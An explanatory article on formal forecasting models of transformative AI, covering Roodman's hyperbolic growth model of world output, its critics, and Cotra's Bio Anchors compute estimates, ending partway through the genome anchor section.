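# Formal models for forecasting transformative AI: Roodman's growth model, Bio Anchors, the Full Takeoff Model and their successors

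## What the models forecast and the tools they share

Quantitative models of transformative AI try to estimate the date, or at least the odds, of artificial intelligence changing the world as deeply as industrialisation did. Most of them appeared from 2020 on, and they came from a handful of research groups and from Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. The idea is older. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the speed of computers with that of the human brain and predicted human-level machines by 2010, a date he moved to 2040 in 1999, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a recent forecast in the same tradition.

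Open Philanthropy had a practical reason to want such models. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, based largely on conversations he had not documented. Ajeya Cotra, who later built the Bio Anchors model for the same funder, told the podcast AXRP that a plausible case for transformative AI in ten to twenty years would change both how much money went to AI risk and how specific the grants could be. A formal model makes its assumptions explicit, so other people can examine and change them, but some of those assumptions are still guesses. The AI Futures Project admits that data support only some of its inputs and that the rest come from intuition.

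### Timelines and takeoff speed

The models produce timelines and estimates of takeoff speed, which are easy to confuse. A timeline is a forecast of the date when AI reaches some milestone. Takeoff speed is how long AI takes to get from one level of capability to a much higher one.

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gives a reason why later AI might go together with a faster takeoff. For example, a forecaster who expects AI to be capable of a fifth of the world's cognitive work in 2058 and all of it in 2060 predicts a two-year takeoff, while one who expects the same milestones in 2030 and 2045 predicts a fifteen-year takeoff. Davidson calls the ratio between the computing power needed to train AI for the second milestone and for the first the effective FLOP gap. If the requirement for the second is held fixed, a narrower gap means that the first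 needs more computing power and so comes later. Useful AI then arrives too late to help much with the research, which delays full automation, but full automation follows soon after because it doesn't need much more computing power than useful AI did.

A short timeline can also go with a fast takeoff, because both follow if AGI is easier to build than people think. This relationship is strong in Davidson's simulations. The AI Futures Project found the same correlation in its runs, but one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, doubts it. He suspects that on a long timeline, so much computing power will have accumulated that the final stretch could be extremely fast.

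People who expect the same AI milestone on the same date can still disagree widely about what follows. On her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra imagines that in 2028 AI automates all the intellectual work of physical technology research. Some people expect a software explosion to follow, and then centuries' worth of new technology within months or even days. Others think AI must first automate the physical side of its own production, including chipmaking, which would take years. Many sceptics expect research to speed up modestly or not at all.

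Forecasters also disagree on where takeoff starts and ends, so a "three-year takeoff" means little unless both points are specified. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured it from AGI to superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond that of humans in virtually every domain. Davidson measures it from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do 100%, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. He concedes that 20% is fairly arbitrary, but notes that a few isolated successes such as automated driving could carry AI past 5%, and that at 50% the world might already have changed beyond recognition.

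### Transformative AI and AGI

Karnofsky's short definition of transformative AI covers any AI that sets off a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. It concerns only effects, so a system could qualify whatever its form, even if it didn't resemble a human mind and lacked many human abilities. His longer definition can be met in several ways. AI might be able to do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It might be able to do, at roughly human cost, the tasks behind most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. Or AI-based weapons or surveillance might themselves drive the transition.

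The definition of transformative AI sets a very high bar. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser reported that most people who encountered the definition thought it meant something like the "fourth industrial revolution", a far smaller change. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the industrial revolution changed them far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did. Cotra quantifies the definition as tenfold faster growth, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five, or grows about 32% a year instead of just under 3%. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use nearly the same threshold for "explosive growth", a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by 30%.

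The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) describes what an AI is able to do. Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 and Shane Legg coined it again independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), and people have disagreed about its meaning ever since. Davidson defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, which is the most workable definition for forecasting. "Cognitive" covers anything the brain does or that a person could do remotely, so it includes what a plumber works out from looking at a pipe. Davidson also separates performing a task from automating it, since automation requires enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as there are people to replace. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses a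 separate term, "replacement AI", for machines that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

The AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using the word. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all the programming at a company trying to build AGI. In a 2026 update, the project restated the test as whether the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

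Each model forecasts a different event, and the differences are large enough to change the forecast dates. Bio Anchors forecasts the year in which somebody could afford the computing power to train a transformative model. Davidson used its estimates but multiplied the computing requirement by ten, because AGI as he defines it is harder to build than transformative AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, add that a capability may exist in a laboratory well before firms deploy it, and firms may deploy it well before it shows up in national statistics. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both be right.

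### Growth and production functions

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year. An economy growing at 2.8% a year doubles every 25 years. Growth is superexponential when the percentage rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes less time than the last, for example 25 years, then 15, then 9. A superexponential curve can reach infinity at a finite date, as it does in David Roodman's model of world economic history.

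To explain why growth might speed up, economists use a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. The best known is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = A · L^α · K^(1−α)

Y is output, L labour, K capital (machines, buildings, computers) and A the level of technology. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters. Erdil and Besiroglu use 0.7. At that value, doubling the workforce alone raises output by 62%, doubling capital alone raises it by 23%, and doubling both doubles it. Each additional unit of either input raises output by less than the one before, but output has no upper limit.

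The missing ceiling is awkward when one input is AI. It implies that enough AI working on half of the economy's tasks could make up for any shortage of people on the other half. The CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") lets the modeller decide how far that is true:

Y = [a · L^ρ + (1−a) · K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here a is the weight on labour, and ρ sets how easily one input replaces the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes. As ρ approaches 0 the formula turns into Cobb-Douglas. When ρ is negative, the scarce input holds everything back. Take an economy in which people do half the work and AI the other half, with equal weights, and hold the human input at 1 while the AI input grows:

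| AI input | ρ = 0.5 (easy substitution) | ρ = 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | ρ = −0.5 (hard substitution) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 3.3 |
| unlimited | unlimited | unlimited | 4 |

A hundredfold increase in AI multiplies output by 30 in one column and by 3.3 in another, and the two columns differ only in ρ. Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which gives the same fourfold ceiling on output when unlimited AI does half the tasks. He describes the evidence behind that guess as only weakly relevant.

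Many papers report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), instead of ρ. Substitution is easy when σ is above 1 and hard when it is below 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, sets σ between research tasks at 0.61, which is a ρ of about −0.64. A few papers write ρ with the opposite sign, including *Switching Economics for Physics and the Carbon Price Inflation* (2016), a critique of the models that economists use for climate policy. It faults CES functions for holding the ease of substitution constant, although substitution between technologies tends to get easier as the newer one spreads. If AI follows that pattern, a ρ estimated from today's economy will overstate future bottlenecks.

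### The research law

Technology does not improve by itself in these models. Research improves it, according to a rule that most of them share in some form:

Ṡ = R^λ · S^(1−β)

S is the level of technology or, in models of AI progress, the efficiency of software. Ṡ is how much S rises per year, and R is research effort. A suitable choice of units removes the constant in front. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate of S, R^λ / S^β.

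The exponent λ measures the returns to effort. It is usually below 1 because teams working in parallel duplicate each other's work. At λ = 0.5, it takes four times the effort to double the rate of progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli notes that AI research has already used up some easy gains, such as deleting duplicate text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

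If λ and β both equal 1 and the research staff stays constant, each doubling of S takes twice as long as the last. If the first takes one year, the next takes two and the one after that four. To keep growth steady, the staff must double each time S does. Economists call growth semi-endogenous when research produces technology but each further advance takes more research than the last. In the American economy as a whole, research has to grow even faster relative to productivity. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate of about 0.32 for the ratio of λ to β, which means that research effort has to grow by roughly 3% for every 1% of productivity growth.

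AI changes the result because it can supply the research effort. If software does all the research, R rises in step with S, and substituting S for R gives Ṡ = S^(1+λ−β). Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows if λ is smaller. Much of the dispute over self-improving AI is about which exponent is larger.

R usually has its own production function, and the choice of function affects the forecast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combines thinking with physical labour and equipment in a Cobb-Douglas function, so enough thinking can make up for a shortage of equipment. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a CES function of researchers and the computing power they need for experiments. If σ in that function is below 1, a shortage of computing power could still hold back research, however many AI researchers there are.

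### Effective compute

The amount of arithmetic that goes into training an AI system is its training compute, counted in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. Better algorithms get more out of each operation, and modellers fold that improvement into one number, effective compute. Davidson writes it, for the largest training run at a given time, as a product:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

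If algorithms become twice as efficient, chips deliver three times as much computation per dollar and the budget grows fivefold, effective compute rises thirtyfold, or about one and a half orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Because the terms multiply, their growth rates add, so a forecaster can project each separately and add the results.

The convenience depends on Davidson's strong assumption that some amount of compute, perhaps an enormous one, would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, and that all later ideas only reduce the amount needed. Anyone who thinks AGI needs a kind of algorithm that nobody had in 2020, however much compute is available, has reason to distrust the number. The product also leaves out data. Tadepalli uses the term differently, for the compute that runs finished AI systems as researchers, measured by the number of human researchers they equal.

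### Monte Carlo simulation

Most of these inputs are uncertain, some by many orders of magnitude. Modellers therefore use Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model many times, drawing every input at random from a range the modeller has chosen, and produces a distribution of results. Davidson ran his model 10,000 times. He made related inputs correlate, so that a run with fast-growing spending on software research tended to have fast-growing spending on chips too, and he redrew the inputs whenever they implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy.

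Running a model on random draws of its inputs can correct the impression left by running it only on best guesses. Tadepalli's model produces a self-sustaining acceleration of AI research when every input is set to its central value, but it does so in only 49% of the random draws.

A distribution of this kind reflects only uncertainty about the inputs, within the ranges the modeller thought reasonable. If the equations are wrong, all 10,000 runs share the error. Davidson adjusted his results by eye afterwards to allow for sudden jumps in capability and for delays in deployment that his equations leave out.

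### Three families of model

Models of economic history extend the long record of world output into the future without describing AI at all. Compute-based models estimate how much compute AI will need, often by comparison with the brain, and project when someone will meet that requirement. Models of automation estimate how output or research changes as machines take over tasks from people. The more recent models mostly combine the second and third approaches.

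| Model | Family | What it forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman's model | economic history | the path of world output if its long-run acceleration continues |
| Bio Anchors | compute | the year in which training a transformative model becomes affordable |
| Economists' models of automation and growth | automation | whether and how far growth speeds up, usually without a date |
| Full Takeoff Model (Davidson) | compute and automation | the year AI could automate all cognitive tasks, and the years since it could automate 20% |
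| GATE | compute and automation, with investment decisions | the paths of automation, investment and output |
| Models of AI research automating itself | automation, applied to research | whether software progress can feed on itself, and how fast |
| AI Futures Model and its simpler version | compute and automation | the date of full coding automation; the full model also forecasts the time from there to superintelligence |

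The combined models differ in how they set the compute requirement. The Full Takeoff Model and *GATE* (2025) start from Bio Anchors' method, while the AI Futures Project extrapolates the length of the programming tasks that AI systems can complete. The models share a loop in which effective compute determines which tasks AI can do. A production function turns the work of people and machines into research effort, and the research law turns that effort into better technology, which raises effective compute and starts the loop again. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* has separate CES production functions for hardware research, software research, and ordinary goods and services.

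## Roodman's model of world economic history

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published an equation in *Science* under which the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The date has now passed. The three had fitted a curve to 24 estimates of population since the time of Christ, on the assumption that people who can communicate help one another survive, so that a larger population grows faster. Their best fit was close to

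N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the population and t the year.

The exact day was a joke. According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, a news report from the same year, von Foerster did not expect an infinite population and used the equation to make a point. Actual population nevertheless stayed close to the curve for three more decades. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that it was still above the curve in 1994. By then it was growing at only about half the rate the curve required. The formula gives about 25 billion people for 2019, when the actual number was 7.6 billion.

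World output has followed a similar curve for most of history, and its growth has not slowed as much as population growth has.

### Why the equation reaches infinity

Behind the doomsday date is a short equation:

ẏ = s · y^(1+B)

Here y is the size of the population or the economy, ẏ is how much it grows per year, and s is a constant. Dividing by y gives the growth rate, s · y^B, so B sets how strongly the growth rate responds to size. Growth is exponential when B = 0. When B = 1, roughly what von Foerster found, doubling y doubles its growth rate.

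To solve the equation, collect the y terms on one side, y^(−1−B) dy = s dt, and integrate from a starting value y₀ at time zero:

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − s·B·t

Raising both sides to the power −1/B gives

y = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

If B is above zero, the bracket shrinks by the same amount every year and reaches zero at a finite time, t = y₀^(−B)/(s·B). Because the exponent outside the bracket is negative, y rises to infinity as the bracket falls to zero. A smaller positive B delays this but doesn't prevent it. At B = 1, for example, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the third 250, so infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years.

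### From many factors to one equation

David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, applied this kind of equation to gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. He described the work in a technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), which he posted on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026. He wanted to challenge the usual forecast that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less this century, which rests on the expectation that population growth will slow and poorer countries will eventually finish catching up. That forecast is an inside view, based on the details of the present case. Roodman wanted an outside view, based on how growth has changed in the past.

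He begins with a model close to the ones economics students learn. Output depends on technology (A), capital (K), population (P), human capital, meaning skills and education (H), and natural resources (R):

Y = A · K^0.3 · P^0.3 · H^0.3 · R^0.1

In the standard version, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, technology and labour are exogenous, meaning they grow at fixed rates that nothing else in the model can affect. These fixed rates are why Solow's model predicts steady growth. Roodman makes every factor except natural resources endogenous, so that each grows when the economy reinvests output in it. In his illustration, 25% of output goes into capital, 20% into sustaining the population, 4% into education and 2.5% into research, and each factor also wears out at its own rate.

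Once output feeds back into every factor of production, steady growth almost never happens. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman's companion piece for general readers, gives a simple example. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, human capital and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it doubles all four factors. Doubling labour, capital and human capital doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to invest, the economy adds four units of each factor in the next generation instead of one. Each factor triples, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36.

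In Roodman's model, an economy that doesn't explode decays, and a very small difference in starting conditions can determine which happens. Roodman simulated two Stone Age economies that differed only in their initial technology, capital and human capital, which he set at 0.03117 in one and 0.03107 in the other. The first stagnated for a long time and then exploded around 1800, while the second never escaped poverty.

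In Roodman's model, growth can explode even if ideas get harder to find. The exponent φ, equal to 1−β in the research law, measures how existing technology affects further research. Roodman sets it at −0.5, so each advance makes the next one harder. His example economy would remain unstable at any φ above −9. He calculates a φ of about −3 from American data for 1930 to 2015, which show steeply falling returns to research.

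This model has too many parts to fit to a few dozen uncertain numbers. However, when one factor in it goes to infinity, the others explode or collapse at the same moment, and close to that moment each exploding factor approximately obeys the one-variable equation above. Roodman therefore replaces the whole system with one equation for GWP and adds random noise to stand in for the detail he has left out:

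dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y) dt + σ·√(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

The first term in the bracket is the growth equation again, and δ is depreciation. The last term adds a random shock (dW) at every instant, and σ sets the size of the shocks. Because growth depends on output, a shock also alters all later growth, so a plague or an early invention can move the take-off by thousands of years.

Roodman chose the odd form of the noise term for convenience. Substituting X = Y^(−B) turns the equation into

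dX = (b·X + c) dt + √(2a·X) dW

where a, b and c combine the earlier constants. William Feller studied this process in 1951, and John Cox, Jonathan Ingersoll and Stephen Ross applied it to finance in 1985. It has an exact formula for the probability of every later value, so Roodman can work out how likely each GWP figure is given the one before it, whether the two are 5,000 years apart or nine. Infinite output corresponds to X reaching zero. The drawback is that B now controls the noise as well as the growth, so the model may misjudge how random history has been.

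### The data and the fit

The GWP series starts at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars in 10,000 BCE, when 4 million people lived on $400 a year each, and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019. Most of the early population figures come from a historical atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. The incomes come from the economist Angus Maddison, who estimated them for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 and at shorter intervals after that. For the dates in between, Roodman assumed that income per person rose and fell with population. After 1950 he used one figure per decade, plus 2019, so that short-run ups and downs would not hide the trend. He gave the oldest figures about a third as much weight as the newest.

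He then used maximum likelihood to find the parameters that make the observed series most probable. He estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%, so each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the last. A statistical test firmly rejected constant exponential growth.

When the model starts from 2019, the median year in which GWP becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The model's probability that GWP never becomes infinite is about 10^−69. That figure assumes that the equation is correct and will stay correct, and the chance that it is wrong is far larger.

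The date also depends on which data go in:

| Data | B | Median year of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| From 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |

Roodman only mildly prefers the first row, which leaves out the period before language, when ideas may have spread no faster than the descendants of the people who had them. The fit in the last row includes that period and, strangely, gives a simulated humanity that starts a million years ago a 98% chance of never taking off.

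To check the preferred fit, Roodman simulated 10,000 histories from 10,000 BCE onwards. Actual GWP stays mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. This is an easy test, because he had already fitted the model to the same data. In a harder test, he fitted it only to the data before each date and compared its projections for that date with actual GWP. GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the projections from 1700. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, while the four since 1990 were all low. If the model were right, these percentiles would be spread evenly from 0 to 100. Growth was faster than the model predicted during the industrial revolution and has been slower than it predicted in recent decades.

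### How the slowdown affects the date

A simplified calculation shows how much the recent slowdown matters. It is only an illustration, because it leaves out the noise and depreciation of the full model. Since the current growth rate g equals s·y^B, the formula for the time left before infinity reduces to

time left = 1/(g·B)

At 3% growth and B = 0.55, the time until output becomes infinite is 1/(0.03 × 0.55), or about 61 years, which gives a date of 2080 counting from 2019. For the date to be 2047, growth at the 2019 level of output would have to be 1/(28 × 0.55), or about 6.5%, but in Roodman's data it was 2.9%. The full model has the same problem, since its fitted parameters imply expected growth of about 7% a year at that level of output. Expected growth in the model depends only on the current size of the economy, so the slow growth of recent decades counts as bad luck, and the forecast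 has growth returning to trend immediately.

The next table applies the simplified formula to Roodman's GWP series. The values in the last column are based on each period's actual growth rate and counted forward from the middle of the period.

| Period | Actual growth per year | Growth needed for infinity in 2047 | Year of infinity implied by actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 4.7% | 2.0% | 1994 |
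| 1960–70 | 5.0% | 2.2% | 2001 |
| 1970–80 | 3.8% | 2.6% | 2023 |
| 1980–90 | 3.1% | 3.0% | 2044 |
| 1990–2000 | 3.1% | 3.6% | 2054 |
| 2000–10 | 3.9% | 4.4% | 2052 |
| 2010–19 | 3.6% | 5.8% | 2065 |

World economic growth in the 1960s was more than twice the rate the curve required. Since then it has stayed between 3% and 4%, while the required rate has kept rising, to about 9% by the end of 2026. At a constant growth rate, the time left until output becomes infinite never gets shorter, and at 3% it stays at 61 years.

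*Hyperbolic growth*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, lists doubling times that also show the change. World output took 1,000 years to double by the year 1000. The next doublings took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last ending in 1975, and the one after that took 20 years.

Roodman replies that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and that nobody can tell whether this one is permanent. He also thinks steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration. The most natural source of steady growth would be steady population growth, but American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while income per person kept rising at much the same pace.

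Newer evidence points towards deceleration. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find in *Is Growth Additive?* that total factor productivity, the A in the production function, rises by roughly equal amounts over time, so its percentage growth falls as it gets higher. This seriously weakens the case for expecting acceleration to resume without some new cause. The finding matters less for Roodman's account of the distant past, since statistics good enough to measure productivity exist only for the modern era.

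### The dispute over the distant past

Critics also doubt that growth accelerated continuously before the industrial revolution. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, reviewed the data sets behind the claim and found very little support for it. He traced one widely used set of population estimates, for 10,000 to 400 BCE, to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He thinks the evidence fits a one-off transition at least as well, in which growth stayed low for millennia and then rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution.

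Roodman had tested how sensitive his results were to bad data. He multiplied or divided every GWP figure by an amount that reflected its uncertainty, up to a factor of 2.7 for the oldest. The median date moved only to 2043 or 2050. But this test shifts all the ancient figures in the same direction and barely changes the relative sizes of neighbouring ones, so it does not address Garfinkel's complaint that their sequence may be largely guesswork.

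The evidence for early acceleration depends heavily on how many people were alive in the year 1. In the comments on Garfinkel's essay, Christiano pointed out that, on the standard figures, the population grew about fivefold between then and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years, which is far too much, so growth must have sped up well before industry. He conceded that this argument is fragile. If the population only doubled between the year 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase over the earlier period, which is quite plausible, and the evidence of acceleration largely disappears. He accepted that the error could easily be that large. He thought this left the question open but didn't favour sudden jumps, and he preferred continuous acceleration because it needs fewer parameters.

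Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly argued against the wrong claim. Garfinkel tested whether growth rises in proportion to the size of the economy (B = 1), but any B above zero leads to infinity. The mathematical point is fair, but it doesn't resolve the problems with the ancient data. Garfinkel's regression on population up to 1700 gave a range for the exponent of roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero. Roodman agreed that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, and said he would put significant weight on those episodes all being over. Garfinkel came to find the two accounts about equally plausible.

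The best-developed version of the episodic view, which predates Roodman's model, is economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998, revised 2000). It describes history as a series of exponential growth modes. Hanson's preferred model has three modes, blended with a CES function so that each transition can be sharp or gradual. In this model, world output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it will double every 6.3 years under industry once that transition is complete. Farming replaced hunting abruptly, while industry has been taking over slowly.

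Hanson's curve misses the data by an average of 1.7%. The best-fitting hyperbola, the type of curve von Foerster used, misses by 10% and reaches infinity in 2004. Hanson's curve fits better partly because it has eight adjustable parameters, far more than a hyperbola. Roodman objects that Hanson, like nearly everyone else in this literature, never specified how random errors behave, so nobody can say how much better one model fits than another.

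If the next transition in Hanson's account resembles earlier ones, the economy will start to double every week or two, and the final version of his paper weakly suggests that this could happen within a century. Roodman points out that if the sequence continued, still faster growth modes would arrive at ever shorter intervals, which would also lead to infinite output. But Hanson is extrapolating from only two or three transitions. By his own method, if the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings as farming or hunting did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996.

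### Birth rates and physical limits

For most of history, more output meant more food, more food meant more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output further. In the twentieth century people began having fewer children even as they grew richer. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. Scott Alexander argues in *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) that this fall in fertility broke the loop. Machines replaced some of the missing workers, but they didn't come up with new ideas.

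Roodman answers that output measures a society's capacity to innovate better than population does, because a rich society can spend more on research and education even when it has fewer children. When he fitted his model to population alone, the median year of infinity moved from 2047 to 2175. Using output also makes the forecast depend on money being able to replace people in research, and the growth figures since 1970 show little sign that it has fully done so.

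Infinite output is impossible. Roodman takes the model's prediction of it as a sign that the model stops working sometime before 2047 because a factor it omits becomes important. One such factor could be the time inventions take to spread. This delay would rule out infinite output but still allow output to become enormous. On the trend line he fitted to the data, GWP reaches $500 trillion in 2037, ten times its 2007 level.

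Roodman also ran a version of the many-factor model in which economic activity uses up natural resources that slowly renew themselves. The economy exploded about a thousand years sooner than before, then exhausted its resources and fell to zero. He doesn't offer this as a forecast, because people in the model never change their behaviour as resources run out. But it shows that a model can reproduce accelerating growth without predicting infinite output. He concludes that the long-run path of the world economy is unstable and could turn sharply up or down.

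### What the model says about AI

The model has no variables for AI, chips, algorithms or research laboratories, so a breakthrough in AI would not change the forecast until it showed up in GWP. Cotra's estimate of roughly even odds of transformative AI by 2050 is close to Roodman's 2047, but the two estimates share no inputs.

If growth is going to accelerate again, something has to cause it, and Roodman considers AI the most plausible candidate. Alexander explains that AI could let people turn money into more researchers, as extra food once did by supporting a larger population, but without the wait for children to grow up. More output would pay for more AI researchers, who would raise output further, and the old feedback loop would resume much faster than before. Later models apply the same growth equation to AI software.

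The model is most useful as a reply to people who dismiss transformative AI because the economy has grown at around 3% a year within living memory, but growth rates have changed enormously over ten thousand years. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, similarly concludes that economic extrapolation gives no good reason to rule out transformative AI this century. Roodman doesn't treat 2047 as a prediction. He would give his model a small weight alongside a conventional forecast, which is enough to make extreme outcomes much more likely than under the conventional forecast alone.

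## Bio Anchors: estimating the compute needed for transformative AI

Ajeya Cotra circulated her Bio Anchors report as a draft in 2020. Unlike Roodman's model, the report deals with AI directly. It estimates when somebody will be able to afford to train a single model that would be transformative once many copies were running.

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses two calculations to forecast when transformative AI will arrive. The first estimates how much compute it would have taken to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. The second projects, for each later year, how much compute the biggest spender can buy and how far algorithmic progress will have reduced the requirement. The forecast date is the first year in which the biggest spender can afford the required compute.

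Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra could not measure the compute required directly. She estimated it from six "anchors" drawn from biology, where general intelligence has already appeared once. Each anchor gives a probability distribution that spans many orders of magnitude, and she combined them in a weighted mixture.

### From the brain to a training run

Three of the anchors, which together carry 65% of the weight, take only one number from biology, the speed of the human brain. Cotra's central estimate is that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second. She guesses that a transformative model would need ten times as much, to allow for neural networks being less efficient than brains.

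She counts this per "subjective second", the time a model takes to process as much data as a person can in one second. For a language model, that amount of data is three or four words, according to a 2022 guide to the report by the research group Epoch AI. A model that reads a thousand times faster than a person can read may therefore use a thousand times more compute per real second and still count as the same size as a model that reads at human speed.

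The next step is to estimate the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. A typical neural network does between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time it processes an input. Cotra expects a model working at human speed to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second, since people speak about 2.5 words a second and react to events in about a quarter of a second. Together with the brain estimate, these ranges imply 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. Her median is 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain and about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

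Bigger models need more training data. Cotra's formula is

training FLOP = F × H × K · P^α

F is the model's FLOP per subjective second and P is its number of parameters. The model has to learn from K · P^α data points, each H subjective seconds long. Bio Anchors puts α at about 0.8, based on studies of existing models, so ten times as many parameters require about six times as much data.

For example, suppose a model runs on 10^16 FLOP per subjective second and learns from about 10^14 data points, each nine hours (32,000 seconds) long. Training it would take 10^16 × 32,000 × 10^14, or roughly 3 × 10^34 FLOP. At Cotra's optimistic 2020 price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, this would have cost several thousand times the world's annual output.

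In this formula, a larger F raises the training requirement both directly and indirectly, because it also means more parameters, which need more data. If the brain performed ten times as many computations per second as Cotra estimates, the training requirement would rise about sixtyfold.

### How long each data point has to be

Cotra calls H the effective horizon length. It is roughly the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets its answer at once, while one that runs a company might have to wait years. Cotra found anything from one second to 32 years plausible, a range of nine orders of magnitude, and named this as her largest source of uncertainty. She divided the range into three bands:

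- short horizons run from 1 second to 17 minutes, with a median of 32 seconds;
- medium horizons run from 17 minutes to 12 days, with a median of about nine hours;
- long horizons run from 12 days to 32 years, with a median of one year.

Cotra's argument for long horizons begins with how slowly neural networks learn. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read. DeepMind's AlphaStar needed 400,000 years' worth of play to master the video game StarCraft, which professional players learn in a few years. Cotra thinks a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as quickly as a person does. The standard training algorithm had been in use for decades without getting much closer to that speed, so she expected researchers to train models in the skill of learning itself, an approach called meta-learning. Evolution gave animals this skill by selecting among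 them over generations that lasted months or years. Testing which of two models learns better might take as long.

In 2020 no model could learn an unfamiliar video game in a few hours, as people can. Cotra calculated that training a model to do this would cost about $200 million, even if its size were somewhere between that of a bee's brain and a mouse's. Nobody had a reason to spend that much, so she thought the absence of such models was weak evidence about whether the approach could work.

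There are also good reasons to expect shorter horizons. Human trainers can reward sensible intermediate steps instead of waiting for the final outcome. A model can build a long argument out of short steps of reasoning. Skills learned on short tasks may also carry over to longer ones. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 beat strong human players with a horizon of about two minutes, far shorter than a match, because its fast tactical play made up for mediocre strategy. Several researchers told Cotra that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the compute used in training.

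The median requirement rises from 10^31 FLOP with short horizons to 3 × 10^34 with medium ones and 10^38 with long ones. Karnofsky writes in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) that technical reviewers found the choice of horizon the most contentious part of the analysis. Some of them thought the most important tasks would take much less compute to learn than Cotra assumed, and he agreed that she had erred on the side of caution.

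### The genome, a lifetime and all of evolution

The genome anchor keeps the brain's computing speed and a horizon of 1 to 32 years but uses far fewer parameters, matching their number to the 750 million bytes of information in human DNA. The reasoning is that evolution searched through genomes that grow into brains, a much smaller space than all possible brains, and researchers might be able to do the same. The median compute requirement is 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

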